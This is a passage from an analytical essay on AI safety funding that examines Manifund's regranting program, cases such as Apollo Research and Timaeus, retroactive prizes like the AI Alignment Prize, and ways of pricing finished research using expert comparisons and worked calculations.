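Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the Future Fund, suggested in 2023 that Manifund try regranting and introduced it to the anonymous donor, who gave $1.5 million. Manifund's staff already knew the model from the recipient's side, since an offer from a Future Fund regrantor had started the first investment round of their sister company, Manifold. They also had a website and a payment system from the forecasting mini-grants, and they were free until those projects finished.

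The donor's five regrantors had excellent credentials but little time, and most made few grants. The exception was Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who made nine. Manifund was happier with the regrantors with $50,000 budgets, several of whom had never made grants before.

By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The cycle from spring 2025 to mid-2026 used $2.0 million of its $2.1 million budget. Its 146 grants break down as follows:

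| Size of grant | Number | Total | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 82 | $257,000 | 13% |
| $10,000 to $49,999 | 54 | $881,000 | 44% |
| $50,000 to $99,999 | 6 | $345,000 | 17% |
| $100,000 or more | 4 | $500,000 | 25% |

Manifund rounds most of the sums to the nearest thousand, so these totals are approximate. The average grant was about $13,600, but half were below roughly $6,500. The largest was Nanda's $200,000 for Forethought, which studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. The smallest was $50, which Nuño Sempere gave to each of two projects. One was Apart Research, which received $100,000 from another regrantor, Richard Ngo, in the same month. A $50 grant pays for almost nothing, but other donors can see from it that someone has looked at the project and likes it. Other tiny grants had a practical use, such as $502 to help a researcher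 travel from China to a conference on controlling AI systems.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research was a few months old when it asked Manifund's regrantors for about $600,000 to hire three more researchers. Tristan Hume of Anthropic gave $200,000, Hubinger gave $100,000 and Marcus Abramovitch, one of the judges in the forecasting round, gave about $10,000.

They explained their decisions in the comments on Apollo Research's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*. Hubinger wrote that Apollo's plan to test models for deception and look inside them for signs of it was close to what he would have designed himself. He worried that Apollo might grow too fast and that a small outside group would struggle to get access to the most advanced models. Hume noted that earlier work by two of the founders had contributed to Anthropic's interpretability research. He also thought a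 London office could hire talented people who would have trouble getting a US visa.

Chen played devil's advocate, arguing that Apollo would probably attract plenty of other money and that Manifund might do more good with small grants to new groups. Apollo already had $1,535,480 from Open Philanthropy (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023), about $500,000 from SFF's speculators and less than $200,000 from others. Apollo replied that this covered its existing team for about a year but not the new hires. Several funders had assumed someone else would fill the gap.

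Three years later, the choice of organization looks very good. Apollo has grown from eight people to around 40, and its work with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it the access to advanced models that Hubinger had worried it might not get. But the regrants made up only about an eighth of its early money, enough to pay for one or two researchers for a year at Apollo's estimate of $150,000 to $250,000 each. Without the regrants, Apollo might have grown more slowly, but it would almost certainly have existed. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) concedes that this grant is less exciting than some others because it came after $2 million from larger funders.

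### Timaeus

Manifund has a better claim to have discovered Timaeus. In summer 2023, Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues proposed six months of research on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it learns. They wanted to find out whether networks go through sudden changes, called phase transitions, that researchers could detect and explain. They wrote in their Manifund proposal that they had not yet secured other funding. Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland, gave $100,000 because he thought the team could tackle the problem. Three other regrantors brought the total to $143,200.

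The team had promised papers and a clear idea of whether the approach was worth pursuing. It published many papers, and Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* describes the approach as validated. Jesse Richardson agrees in *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), but worked for Manifund and admitted having only a shallow understanding of the research. Later funders' decisions are more independent evidence. SFF gave $455,000 that autumn, and Coefficient Giving gave $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026, Timaeus announced it was merging into a new organization, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have found its early money elsewhere, but that the regrants let it start several months sooner.

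Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates what a startup investor would have earned by making the same bet. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. If Timaeus deserves credit for 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, its funding grew 53-fold. Manifund multiplies its own $143,000 by 53 to get $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had budgeted for regranting since 2023.

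But early investors own a smaller share of a company each time it sells new stock. Manifund treats each year's donations as one funding round in which Timaeus sells a fixed share of itself. If that share were 20%, the first backers would keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of their original stake after the rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Their return would fall to about 27-fold, or $3.9 million, which is less than the regranting budget. The 20% credit for Resolution is also a guess, though Manifund considers it conservative. And a large grant shows that Coefficient Giving expects good work from Resolution, not that the early research made AI safer.

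### Do experts find what foundations miss?

The best example is one of the smallest grants. In 2023, regrantor Joel Becker learned that Robert Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, was unsure whether to ask AI companies for help with a research project. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time, which Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. No foundation could have considered this grant, because Long had not applied for one. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release.

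Becker had expected his large professional network to produce many such cases, but in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* he reported that it had been largely unimportant. Of his eight grants, only Long's depended on private knowledge that he would have had anyway, and only one other came from asking his contacts for recommendations. He suspected that he had spoken to too few people in person and that $50,000 was too little to start an organization. He was the first donor to nearly all of his projects, and he persuaded three people to ask for money who had not planned to. He expected each regrantor's grants to get worse fairly quickly as the budget grew, because one person comes across a limited number of good projects. This is a reason to add regrantors rather than enlarge budgets.

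In the 2025–26 cycle, much of the money went to groups that foundations already knew. The eight best-funded projects received $1.11 million, or 56% of the total, and seven of them had more than one regrantor. Forethought received $365,000 from five regrantors. Four gave $135,000 in total to Lightcone Infrastructure, which had received $2 million from the Future Fund in 2022. One of them, Apollo cofounder Marius Hobbhahn, gave it about half of his remaining budget, although he had meant to fund individuals studying scheming.

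Two of the others replied that Lightcone has trouble getting money from the usual sources. Adam Gleave gave a similar reason for a $100,000 grant to SaferAI, a French group that can't take Open Philanthropy's money. These are good reasons to donate, but they have little to do with specialist knowledge. The foundations had heard of these groups and could not or would not fund them. Any donor who learned that could have funded them instead.

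Richardson treats support from several regrantors as further evidence that a project is good, but that depends on whether they judged it separately. Forethought's backers gave somewhat different reasons. Nanda had asked it to apply because he valued its strategic thinking, while Ethan Perez of Anthropic said its work had changed his own research. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* says two regrantors added money to Timaeus because Hubinger had endorsed it, so their support partly repeated his judgment. Regrantors can also hold back when they see others like a project. Chen remembered a "game of chicken" over Apollo and Timaeus, in which everybody thought both were obviously good but nobody wanted to use their own budget.

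Regranting's advantage is clearest for small grants. Longview, which advises large donors, rarely considers grants below $200,000, and only one grant in the 2025–26 cycle was that large. A foundation would struggle to justify its usual process for a student's $900 conference trip, while a regrantor who knows the student can decide in an afternoon. But grants below $10,000 accounted for only 13% of the money.

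Richardson also listed three grants that suited regranting poorly. One was the grant to SaferAI. Another was $200,000 from Aschenbrenner to Epoch AI for a confidential test of AI abilities. Epoch AI already had large funders, and Richardson feared the test might help companies make their models more capable. The third was $250,000 from Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, to a publication that his own organization was starting. Chen noticed that such grants tended to be large, to go to established groups, and to come from a single, very busy regrantor. He added that none of this made them bad grants.

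### Conflicts of interest

Regrantors are supposed to use what they know about people, which they have usually learned by working with them. Hubinger had mentored Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo, and Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus. He disclosed his connection to Hobbhahn in his comment on Apollo, and Richardson considered his connection to Hoogland an example of regranting at its best. A rule against funding former students would have blocked Hubinger's contribution to Manifund's most celebrated grant.

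Funding one's own organization is harder to defend. Manifund allows it but promises to examine such grants more closely. Richardson thought Hendrycks's grant was a reasonable use of money but pointed out that a donor who admires his organization can give to it directly. What a donor gets from a regrantor is the ability to find other people's projects. Hendrycks disputed the choice of example and said that his earlier $190,000 grant for a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models would have been a fairer one, since it had had time to show results. (That test became a standard in research on making models forget dangerous information.)

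Some regrantors have their own safeguards. Kidd, who runs the training program MATS and advises several other groups, once paid for only part of a project so that other donors would have to agree it was worth funding. This works better than disclosure alone, provided the other donors don't simply defer to Kidd.

A sharper dispute arose when Manifund launched its program in 2023. Chen and his wife, Rachel Weinberg, who was building the website, each had $50,000 to distribute, an arrangement the donor had known about in advance. An anonymous commenter objected that Weinberg had no record as a grantmaker and seemed to owe the role to her marriage. Chen answered that the people building the site needed to use it with real money, and invited readers to judge Weinberg's grants and code. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad, but said that using the site had led to many improvements. Another commenter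 suggested $10,000 would have been enough for testing, which seems right, although Chen thought that would pay for only a single grant.

Some recipients also become regrantors. Hobbhahn's Apollo received money in 2023, and two years later he had a $100,000 regranting budget. Manifund argues in *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) that successful founders recognize other good founders and know promising people. They probably do, but choosing them as regrantors can keep money circulating among the same acquaintances. Another early critic complained that the regrantors seemed to include nobody from Africa or Latin America and few women. Abramovitch replied that he lived in Latin America and that living there had basically no effect on what he funded. Manifund accepted that its group was too concentrated around San Francisco.

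The Future Fund and Manifund dealt with favoritism in opposite ways. The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names secret. Commenters defended this by arguing that applicants would flood known regrantors with requests and tailor proposals to their tastes, and that regrantors would start to wonder why people were being friendly. One commenter admitted that secrecy also makes nepotism harder to detect. Manifund publishes names, grant amounts and reasons, which lets outsiders spot conflicts of interest and helps new groups raise money. Hoogland believed that public support from Manifund's regrantors had helped Timaeus win its SFF grant. But publication can expose recipients' private circumstances, such as medical expenses, so Manifund advises people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere.

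### What happens after the grant

Manifund admitted in its review of 2023 that regrantors and recipients had little contact after the money was paid. Apollo posted a link to a general report on its first year, and later closed its project page with a note saying it had forgotten about the page for a long time. Nobody seems to have checked all 331 grants against what the recipients had promised.

Manifund's case in 2026 instead rests on a handful of successes. It asked Anthropic's Claude to rank its past grants and presented the top five and the eighth. Manifund argues that a few successes are enough because most of the value in giving comes from rare hits. They would be enough if one grant had clearly done more good than the whole program cost, but the calculation for Timaeus is too fragile to show that. Even a funder that chooses no better than average will have some impressive recipients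 if it makes hundreds of grants in a growing field.

A random sample of grants would be more informative, especially alongside projects that regrantors turned down. Manifund is well placed to do this because its applications are public, including the 150 from its 2023 open call.

Better records would also help Manifund set budgets. In summer 2023, its *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* announced another $50,000 each for Hubinger and Abramovitch for excellent grants they had made only weeks earlier. By then Manifund had seen their reasoning and effort, but no results. If it can raise $5 million for 2026, it hopes to give 15 "proven" regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. Without regular follow-up, it will mostly count regrantors as proven because their recipients became well known.

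## How much AI safety money is paid after results

A funder can pay for finished work without certificates, investors or a market. Several donors have done this for AI safety research since 2017, but their known payments total only about $250,000. Coefficient Giving alone gave the field roughly $409 million in 2025.

### The AI Alignment Prize

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017), two writers on the forum LessWrong, ran the AI Alignment Prize with Paul Christiano's money. They offered $5,000 for new ideas about how to give future AI systems goals that match humanity's. Entries had to be first published online in November or December 2017. The organizers set no narrower target and left the final judgment to Christiano. The prize was announced in advance, but the judges decided what counted as a success only after reading the entries, much as a retroactive funder does.

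| Round | Entries | Prizes | Total paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, November to December 2017 | At least 40 | 6 | $15,000 | At most $375 |
| 2, January to April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3, April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4, July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The total was $60,000. (LessWrong's page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* puts it at $50,000, but the sums it lists for the four rounds add up to $60,000.)

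Some of this money clearly went to work that was already under way. The $5,000 first prize in round 2 went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper (Mowshowitz and Slepnev 2018), and a reader asked why the prize should reward something they had been writing anyway. Christiano evidently wrote the reply, since its writer mentioned that he would keep any savings. He wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money. He also feared that if the judges paid only for work the prize had caused, every winner would have to make it look as if the prize had made a difference.

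The rules for round 3 went further and allowed anything published since January 1, 2018. The round opened only in April, when more than half of the eligible period was already over.

Two winners said they might not have finished their work without the prize, or would have finished it later. Scott Garrabrant won the first round with a post about what goes wrong when people optimize a stand-in for their real goal. In the comments on *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018), Garrabrant said the post had sat in a drafts folder for months, 20% written, and would probably have stayed unfinished. Finishing it also led to other public posts. Vanessa Kosoy, whose research agenda won first prize in round 3 according to Mowshowitz and Slepnev, said she would have written it much later or not at all. Their two awards totaled $12,500, about a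 fifth of the total. Alexander Turner, who came second in round 3, had developed his idea in his spare time, partly for a job application and a statistics project.

One person who had lost interest in the AI Alignment Prize complained that it mostly went to people who would have done the work anyway. Another commenter defended these payments as necessary to change expectations, because researchers will plan six months of work around a reward only if they trust it will still exist when they finish. That is a good argument for a lasting prize, but the organizers never promised more than one round ahead. They ended the prize because fewer people were taking part each time (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019, *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*).

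### Payments without a contest

In September 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament it had held the year before, in which forecasters and experts estimated the risk of human extinction. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but it considered the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI and hoped the payment would encourage more such criticism (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). In December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, it had already recommended $6.3 million, 84 times as much, for the institute's future research.

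Alex Lintz, who works on AI governance, received $38,952 through Manifund. The project's description on Manifund calls the grant mostly retroactive funding for work on AI safety communication strategy, combined with support for a career transition. A funder who pays for both is partly betting on what the recipient will do next. Longterm Wiki's *Funding for AI safety comms strategy & career transition support* lists the grant among more than 350 others from Manifund, so similar payments could easily go unnoticed in grant databases.

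The clearest current example is the Corrigibility Research Fund, which Max Harms manages for Lightcone Infrastructure. Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the fund paid $27,000 in prizes for existing work in July 2026 and $48,000 in September. It also gave $132,000 in ordinary grants, so more than a third of the money it paid out went to existing work.

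### The share of total funding

Manifund's bulletin, last updated on November 1, estimates how much each major philanthropic funder gives. Its estimates total about $566 million for 2025, and its forecasts total about $1.85 billion for 2026. The table divides these sums by when and how researchers receive the money.

| Kind of funding | Period | Sum | Estimates and overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective grants: Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $409 million | Estimate from public grants |
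| Prospective grants: Coefficient Giving | 2026 | $1 billion | Forecast, covering catastrophic risks in general |
| Prospective grants: other funders, without Manifund | 2025 | About $151 million | Estimate; may count some money twice |
| Prospective grants: other funders, without Manifund | 2026 | About $844 million | Forecast; may count some money twice |
| Manifund, all programs | 2025 | $6 million | Estimate; includes regrants and some other funders' grants |
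| Manifund, all programs | 2026 | $8 million | Forecast with the same overlaps |
| Regrants: FTX Future Fund | To mid-June 2022 | $11 million | AI projects only |
| Regrants: Manifund | Spring 2025 to mid-2026 | $2.0 million | Already part of Manifund's totals |
| Certificates: ACX Grants market | 2024 | About $50,000 from investors | Mostly outside AI safety; no known retroactive payment |
| Retroactive: AI Alignment Prize | 2017–2018 rounds | $60,000 | Partly an announced prize |
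| Retroactive: Forecasting Research Institute | 2023 | $75,000 | |
| Retroactive: Alex Lintz | Undated | $38,952 | Includes some career support |
| Retroactive: Corrigibility Research Fund | July to September 2026 | $75,000 | |

The 2025 figure for Coefficient combines $324.3 million from its AI fund with $85 million from a broader catastrophic risk fund, though some of that $85 million may have gone to work on other dangers. But Coefficient's public database leaves out large AI grants, such as the $160 million for Resolution in 2026.

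These uncertainties hardly affect the comparison. The Corrigibility Research Fund's prizes amount to about $4 for every $100,000 that funders expect to give in 2026. Even if ten times as much retroactive funding had gone unnoticed, the figure would still be below $50 per $100,000.

### Why so few funders pay afterwards

No large funder has promised to buy finished safety research. *What happened to impact markets?* names Coefficient as a possible buyer, but Coefficient's main new offer in autumn 2026 was Project Tailwind, a call for people to start AI safety organizations. It offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million, depending on how far along the organization is, all for future work. Without a large buyer, researchers have no reason to plan on being paid after they finish.

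Most AI safety researchers need a salary while they work. A reader who had considered entering the AI Alignment Prize thought a winning entry would take about a month, and the average entry in round 4 earned $2,000. In 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $50,000 for six months of one researcher's salary, or about $8,300 a month, with no risk of losing to a better entry. One organizer said nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000.

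A commenter suggested that prizes might work if a productive researcher could live on them. Giving 50 researchers $100,000 each would cost $5 million a year, which Coefficient could easily afford, but the researchers would still have to get through the first year without an income.

Money spent on past work also can't fund new work. The Corrigibility Research Fund chose eight of more than 100 applicants in its first grant round and gave them an average of $16,500 each. The $75,000 it spent on prizes would have paid for four or five more grants of that size. The prizes may be the better use of money if they persuade other people to work on corrigibility unasked, but that benefit is uncertain, while a fund that rejects over 90% of its applicants definitely gives up grants it could have made.

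Small, unusual payments can also be hard to administer. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's most exciting grants, including ones to individuals and for-profit companies, took up disproportionate time and created legal risks for its parent charity. Paying a freelancer for last year's blog posts would probably have been just as difficult.

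### Whether grant renewal does the same job

Established researchers may not need retroactive funding, because funders already consider past results when they decide on the next grant. For example, Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* (2021) reports that one of the fund's managers was happy to recommend $50,000 for six months of open-ended work by John Wentworth because his earlier safety research had been consistently impressive to them. (A private donor was asked to pay, since some of the work might have fallen outside the fund's scope.) Researchers who expect funders to do this have a strong incentive to do good research now.

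The objection is largely right for people who want to stay in the field. But a renewal covers the cost of the next project, however valuable the last one was. Suppose a researcher on $80,000 a year produces a result that a funder would have paid $1 million for. A renewal pays another $80,000 for another year's work. A retroactive payment could be far larger and would require no further work.

Renewals also go only to people with a next project. A student who returns to an unrelated degree or a volunteer group that has broken up can't renew a grant, even if their past work was excellent. Lintz was changing careers, which is when a payment for past work is most useful. Funders can also refuse a renewal for reasons that have little to do with research. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommended grant because it objected to the recipient's public statements. A retroactive funder could be just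 as selective, but a seller with several possible buyers would not depend on one funder's approval.

The biggest difference is in what the first funders get. Coefficient's $3.5 million for Timaeus rewarded the team, but the regrantors who had supplied its first $143,000 got nothing back. Manifund complains that this gives good early donors too little influence. It imagines that its regrantors could have sold a stake when Timaeus merged into Resolution and spent the proceeds on new projects.

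A plain refund of the $143,000 would have cost about 4% of Coefficient's $3.5 million and let the regrantors make ten more grants of their usual size. It would not have covered their losses on failed projects.

SFF and the Lightcone Commons reward early backers to some extent by enlarging or refilling their budgets. Manifund argued in 2025 that regranting budgets resemble retroactive funding, since many of that year's regrantors had previously received Manifund grants. But regrantors have to give this money away, so it can't repay the savings they spent on their own research.

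Owning shares doesn't guarantee that successful funders will have more to spend on safety, either. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that, by default, it would donate its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, to avoid a financial interest in companies that its policy work could affect. This is a sensible precaution, but it means that any profits from those stakes will fund malaria prevention instead of more safety research.

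### New money from AI companies

Employees of AI companies may soon give away billions of dollars, and the Long-Term Future Fund's managers reported that other funders were already asking how to spend it. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that all the big donors except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. By November it had not published a list of the grants or offered a way to apply. Manifund wants AI company employees to finance their own regranting budgets, which would also pay for work in advance.

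Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that these donors have a special reason to pay later. If their investments are growing very fast, a promise to pay in a few years costs them much less than a grant today. Advanced AI might also help judge the entries by then.

A reader pointed out that the first argument works only if the donor's money grows faster than the researcher's. When success and payment are certain, the break-even payment for a project that costs C is C(1 + r)^T, where r is the backer's required yearly return and T the wait in years. If the donor's investments grow by g a year, the donor has to set aside

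C × ((1 + r) / (1 + g))^T

today. This is less than C only when g is greater than r. If the donor's shares double in a year and the backer wants 10%, a $100,000 project requires a payment of $110,000, for which the donor sets aside $55,000. If the backer could have bought the same shares, the payment rises to $200,000 and the donor saves nothing. A promise backed by AI shares also loses its value if the shares collapse.

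Another reader proposed a $1 billion fund to reward whoever did the most to make things go well in each of ten years. Each year would be judged by ten juries, the first one year later and the last ten years later, and each jury would award $10 million. This would give slow results time to show, but nobody has offered to fund the proposal.

The largest commitment is SFF's prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies. The companies would help inspect one another under independent supervision, looking for security risks such as leaks or models escaping their test environments before release. Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million and will add up to $5 million more if other funders contribute twice what he adds. Even the minimum is about 20 times all known retroactive payments combined. But the prize has a published target and pays for inspections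 rather than research. AI companies can also easily fund an inspection while they wait for the prize money.

For finished research, the only comparable plan seems to be the Corrigibility Research Fund's hope of awarding at least another $60,000 in December 2026.

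## Pricing finished safety research

Max Harms has to decide what finished work is worth before the Corrigibility Research Fund can award its December prizes. Scott Alexander argues in *Impact Markets* that success is easier to see than to predict. That holds for a malaria cure, because people can count the lives it saves. The value of AI safety research is harder to judge, even when everyone agrees on what a team did.

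### What a funder can't observe

When a malaria drug works, fewer people die where doctors use it than in similar places where they don't. Much safety research aims to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, and nobody can compare our world with one where the research wasn't done. Suppose a research program, if it works, lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade from 10% to 9%. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then 91% if the program works and 90% if it doesn't. If the decade passes without a catastrophe, a funder who started out 50% confident that the program works should now be 50.3% confident.

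*How do we know that "good research" is good?* (Ruby, 2024) describes two ways to recognize good research. The better way is direct evaluation, which means checking whether the research works. Nobody can do this yet for methods of aligning a superintelligent AI, because no such system exists to test them on. The alternative, which Ruby calls eigen-evaluation, relies on respected researchers' opinions of one another's work. A prize jury relies on much the same kind of opinion, so it will tend to repeat any mistakes the field already makes.

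Some evidence of a paper's value appears only after years. The Corrigibility Research Fund (2026) allows excellent work to win more than once, potentially in future years, so a judge who undervalues a paper now can correct the mistake later. But authors can't count on a second prize, and a seed investor would pay little for the chance of one.

A funder also has to guess when somebody else would have found the same result. If another team was six months behind, the first team's work gave the field the result six months earlier, which may still be valuable. Manifund cites a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research, and argues that starting a safety project three months earlier could matter a great deal. The gap between teams is hard to estimate, though, because rivals usually stop working on a problem once one team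 has published, and nobody learns how close they were.

### When safety work also speeds up AI

People can agree on the results of a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring what AI systems can do, and still dispute whether those results help. An Open Philanthropy staff member who announced two requests for proposals on measuring language models' abilities expected large benefits from a shared scientific understanding of these abilities. The measurements could also speed up AI by revealing commercial uses, attracting investment or helping developers improve their designs, but the staff member thought the benefits were greater.

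defun (2024), in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, disagreed with how the money was spent, pointing out that at least two of the grants went to professors who were themselves building AI agents. One grant gave Princeton University $1,045,620 for a benchmark of agents' software engineering.

Suppose researchers everywhere use such a benchmark. One funder values its benefit to safety at $4 million and the harm from faster AI progress at $3 million, so values the benchmark at $1 million. A second funder agrees about the benefit but puts the harm at $5 million, so values the benchmark at −$1 million. Evidence that even more developers use it won't settle the disagreement, because wider use increases both the benefit and the harm.

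Harms also worries about this in the Corrigibility Research Fund's *How I’m evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, agreeing with Neel Nanda that safety work which doesn't advance capabilities is probably bad safety work, but arguing that researchers should worry much more about the side effects. A commenter on the fund's launch argued that public work on corrigibility does far more harm than good in expectation, since nobody has a realistic plan for ensuring that the people who control corrigible AI systems use them well. The fund replied that it had already set aside some retroactive prize money for a critic of corrigibility. This is a sensible use of the money, because a good argument about whether a field is harmful is useful whichever side turns out to be right.

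### Five ways to price one paper

Suppose a team spends $80,000 developing a method that detects when a language model is lying by examining its internal activity. A year after the paper comes out, three outside research groups and one AI company are using the method. Nobody knows whether it would work on a much more capable model. The table shows five ways to price the paper, using invented figures.

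| Method | Calculation | Price | What it rewards | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tariff | $20,000 for a new method, plus $5,000 for each of four users | $40,000 | Results that anyone can count | Quality, and uses the tariff doesn't list |
| Comparison with a named past result | 60% as good as a paper the funder values at $100,000 | $60,000 | Work that resembles earlier successes | Unusual work, and mistakes about the earlier paper |
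| The grant a funder would have made knowing the outcome | Saves the field $200,000 a year, nine months earlier than a rival would have | $150,000 | Results nobody else was about to produce | Benefits the funder can't yet see |
| Pairwise comparison by experts | Eight times as valuable as a paper worth $25,000 | $200,000 | Work that experts admire | Whatever all the experts overlook |
| Competing buyers | An auction among funders who value it at $0, $90,000 and $250,000 | Just over $90,000 | Work that at least two funders want | Value to everyone except the top two bidders, and any harm |

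A tariff is the easiest method for researchers to plan around, and it suits some charitable work. Devansh Mehta, whose journalism project divided the judges in the forecasting mini-grants, first planned to assess Indian nonprofits with the Robin Hood Foundation's formulas for putting a dollar value on social benefits. In *Verifying and Quantifying the Outcomes of Nonprofits*, Mehta later reported using GPT-4 to value 5,000 reports of local improvements, for sale at $50 to $500 each. Typical reports concerned unpaid wages or a lack of clean water, and an evaluator can find out how many people such a problem affected. But there is no accepted formula for valuing a lie detector that might matter in ten years. A team could also inflate its user count by asking friends to become users, just as people can inflate Optimism's indicators.

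Pricing a paper at the grant a funder would have made with hindsight comes closest to what the funder wants to know, but the price depends heavily on how far behind a hypothetical rival is assumed to be. If the rival was three months behind instead of nine, the paper is worth $50,000, which is less than it cost.

The pairwise price combines two estimates from the same expert. In a direct comparison, the expert says the paper is four times as valuable as the $25,000 paper. The expert also says it is twice as valuable as a third paper and that the third paper is eight times as valuable as the $25,000 one, which implies a ratio of 16. The geometric mean of the two estimates is √(4 × 16) = 8. Jonas Moss's *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* favors asking for comparisons because this is more concrete than asking what a piece of research is worth.

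Exchange rates between achievements are concrete only if everyone knows what they are comparing. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* asked people for such rates, including one for a 5% improvement in how competently the US government handles AI risk. One person replied that "5%" was so badly defined that any clarification would probably change their answers wildly.

In the auction, the funder willing to pay the most only has to outbid the next highest bidder. If the other two funders dropped out, the same paper could sell for the lowest price the team would accept.

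### Experiments with expert judges

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) tried pairwise comparison with six researchers. Each spent one to two hours comparing 15 works, which ranged from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum to Shannon's founding paper on information theory. They used an app to record how many times as valuable they thought one work was as another.

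The six researchers ranked the works in fairly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much more valuable some were than others. Fin Moorhouse rated the best work about 126,000 times as valuable as the worst, while Gavin Leech put the ratio at about 4 trillion. The average researcher's ratio was about 40 million. If a funder divided $100,000 among the works in proportion to value at that ratio, the lowest-ranked work would receive less than a cent.

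The researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's step-by-step comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but when Yagudin compared the two directly, the ratio was 33.

In the comments, Leech defended the huge ratios by comparing a stub of a wiki article with the book *Superintelligence*. The stub might have 100,000 times fewer readers, concern an issue 1,000 times less important and make 1,000 times fewer new points, which multiplies to a ratio of 100 billion. Another participant, Linch Zhang, said he had very little intuition about the effects of research without thinking deeply about each case, because most of the value depends on rare events, such as a report changing one funder's decision. Zhang had also rated one of his own posts higher than the other participants did, which is a reason not to let authors value their own work.

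Later that year, Sempere (2022) ran a similar study, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. Six researchers, four of them from the first study, estimated with hindsight how much difference each of nine grants had made. Most of them first used the comparison app and then a tree of comparisons, with a year of Paul Christiano's work as the common standard. They then looked at both sets of answers, gave a best guess, discussed the grants for an hour and guessed again. The process took each person two to three hours.

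For the same researcher and grant, the app and the tree produced 90% confidence ranges that did not overlap in 19 of 45 cases.

The researchers' final estimates, made after the discussion, mostly agreed, but overlapping ranges can still imply very different prices. The researchers divided about 100 points among the nine grants. For a grant to the Oxford AI governance group now known as GovAI, one researcher's range was 48 to 90 points and another's was −16 to 54. At $10,000 a point, the first range implies a price between $480,000 and $900,000, and the second implies anything from nothing to $540,000. Sempere thought the ranges were generally too narrow and considered the agreement only a weak sign of accuracy, since it could have come from social pressure as well as shared knowledge.

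The study took 2.6 to 4.9 hours of work per grant. At $50 an hour, that costs $130 to $245, which is trivial for a $400,000 grant but too much for a $500 prize.

For weighty decisions, Sempere recommends setting out each step by which the work could reduce risk. A quick estimate for GovAI assumed a 12% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then appear in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the company to build it. Sempere guessed that GovAI had raised the chance of a good outcome in that case from 50% to 55%. The reduction in existential risk is therefore

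0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162,

or about 0.16 percentage points. Sempere's answer was 0.081 points, apparently because the calculation also multiplied by the initial 50%. A second version used ranges instead of single numbers and gave 0.52 points, but the averages of those ranges multiply to only about 0.056.

Readers can find and correct these slips, which is an advantage of the method. Nobody can check the judgment of the researcher who initially assigned the GovAI grant 71% of the combined value of all nine grants. But the estimate still depends on the improvement from 50% to 55%, which Sempere inferred mainly from Allan Dafoe's senior position at DeepMind.

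The method also produces values that no funder could pay. Sempere cites Zhang's estimate that reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth spending $100 million to $1 billion. At that rate, a reduction of 0.16 points is worth $1.6 billion to $16 billion, while Open Philanthropy's grant was $429,770. These values can help a funder decide which work to support, but the price has to depend on what it takes to get more work of that kind.

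Judges also need to know what a project produced. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched online for the results of 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them. Eleven did as well as expected or better, and six did worse. Sempere found very little information about the other six, which accounted for 36% of the money. Some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so a lack of information did not always mean failure. A retroactive funder can avoid some of this searching by asking sellers for evidence.

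Sempere kept most of the individual verdicts private because they were speculative and a wrong one could hurt the person being judged. Final prices in a certificate round are hard to keep private because investors need to see them, so a researcher whose certificate sells for nothing in effect gets a bad public review.

### Language models as judges

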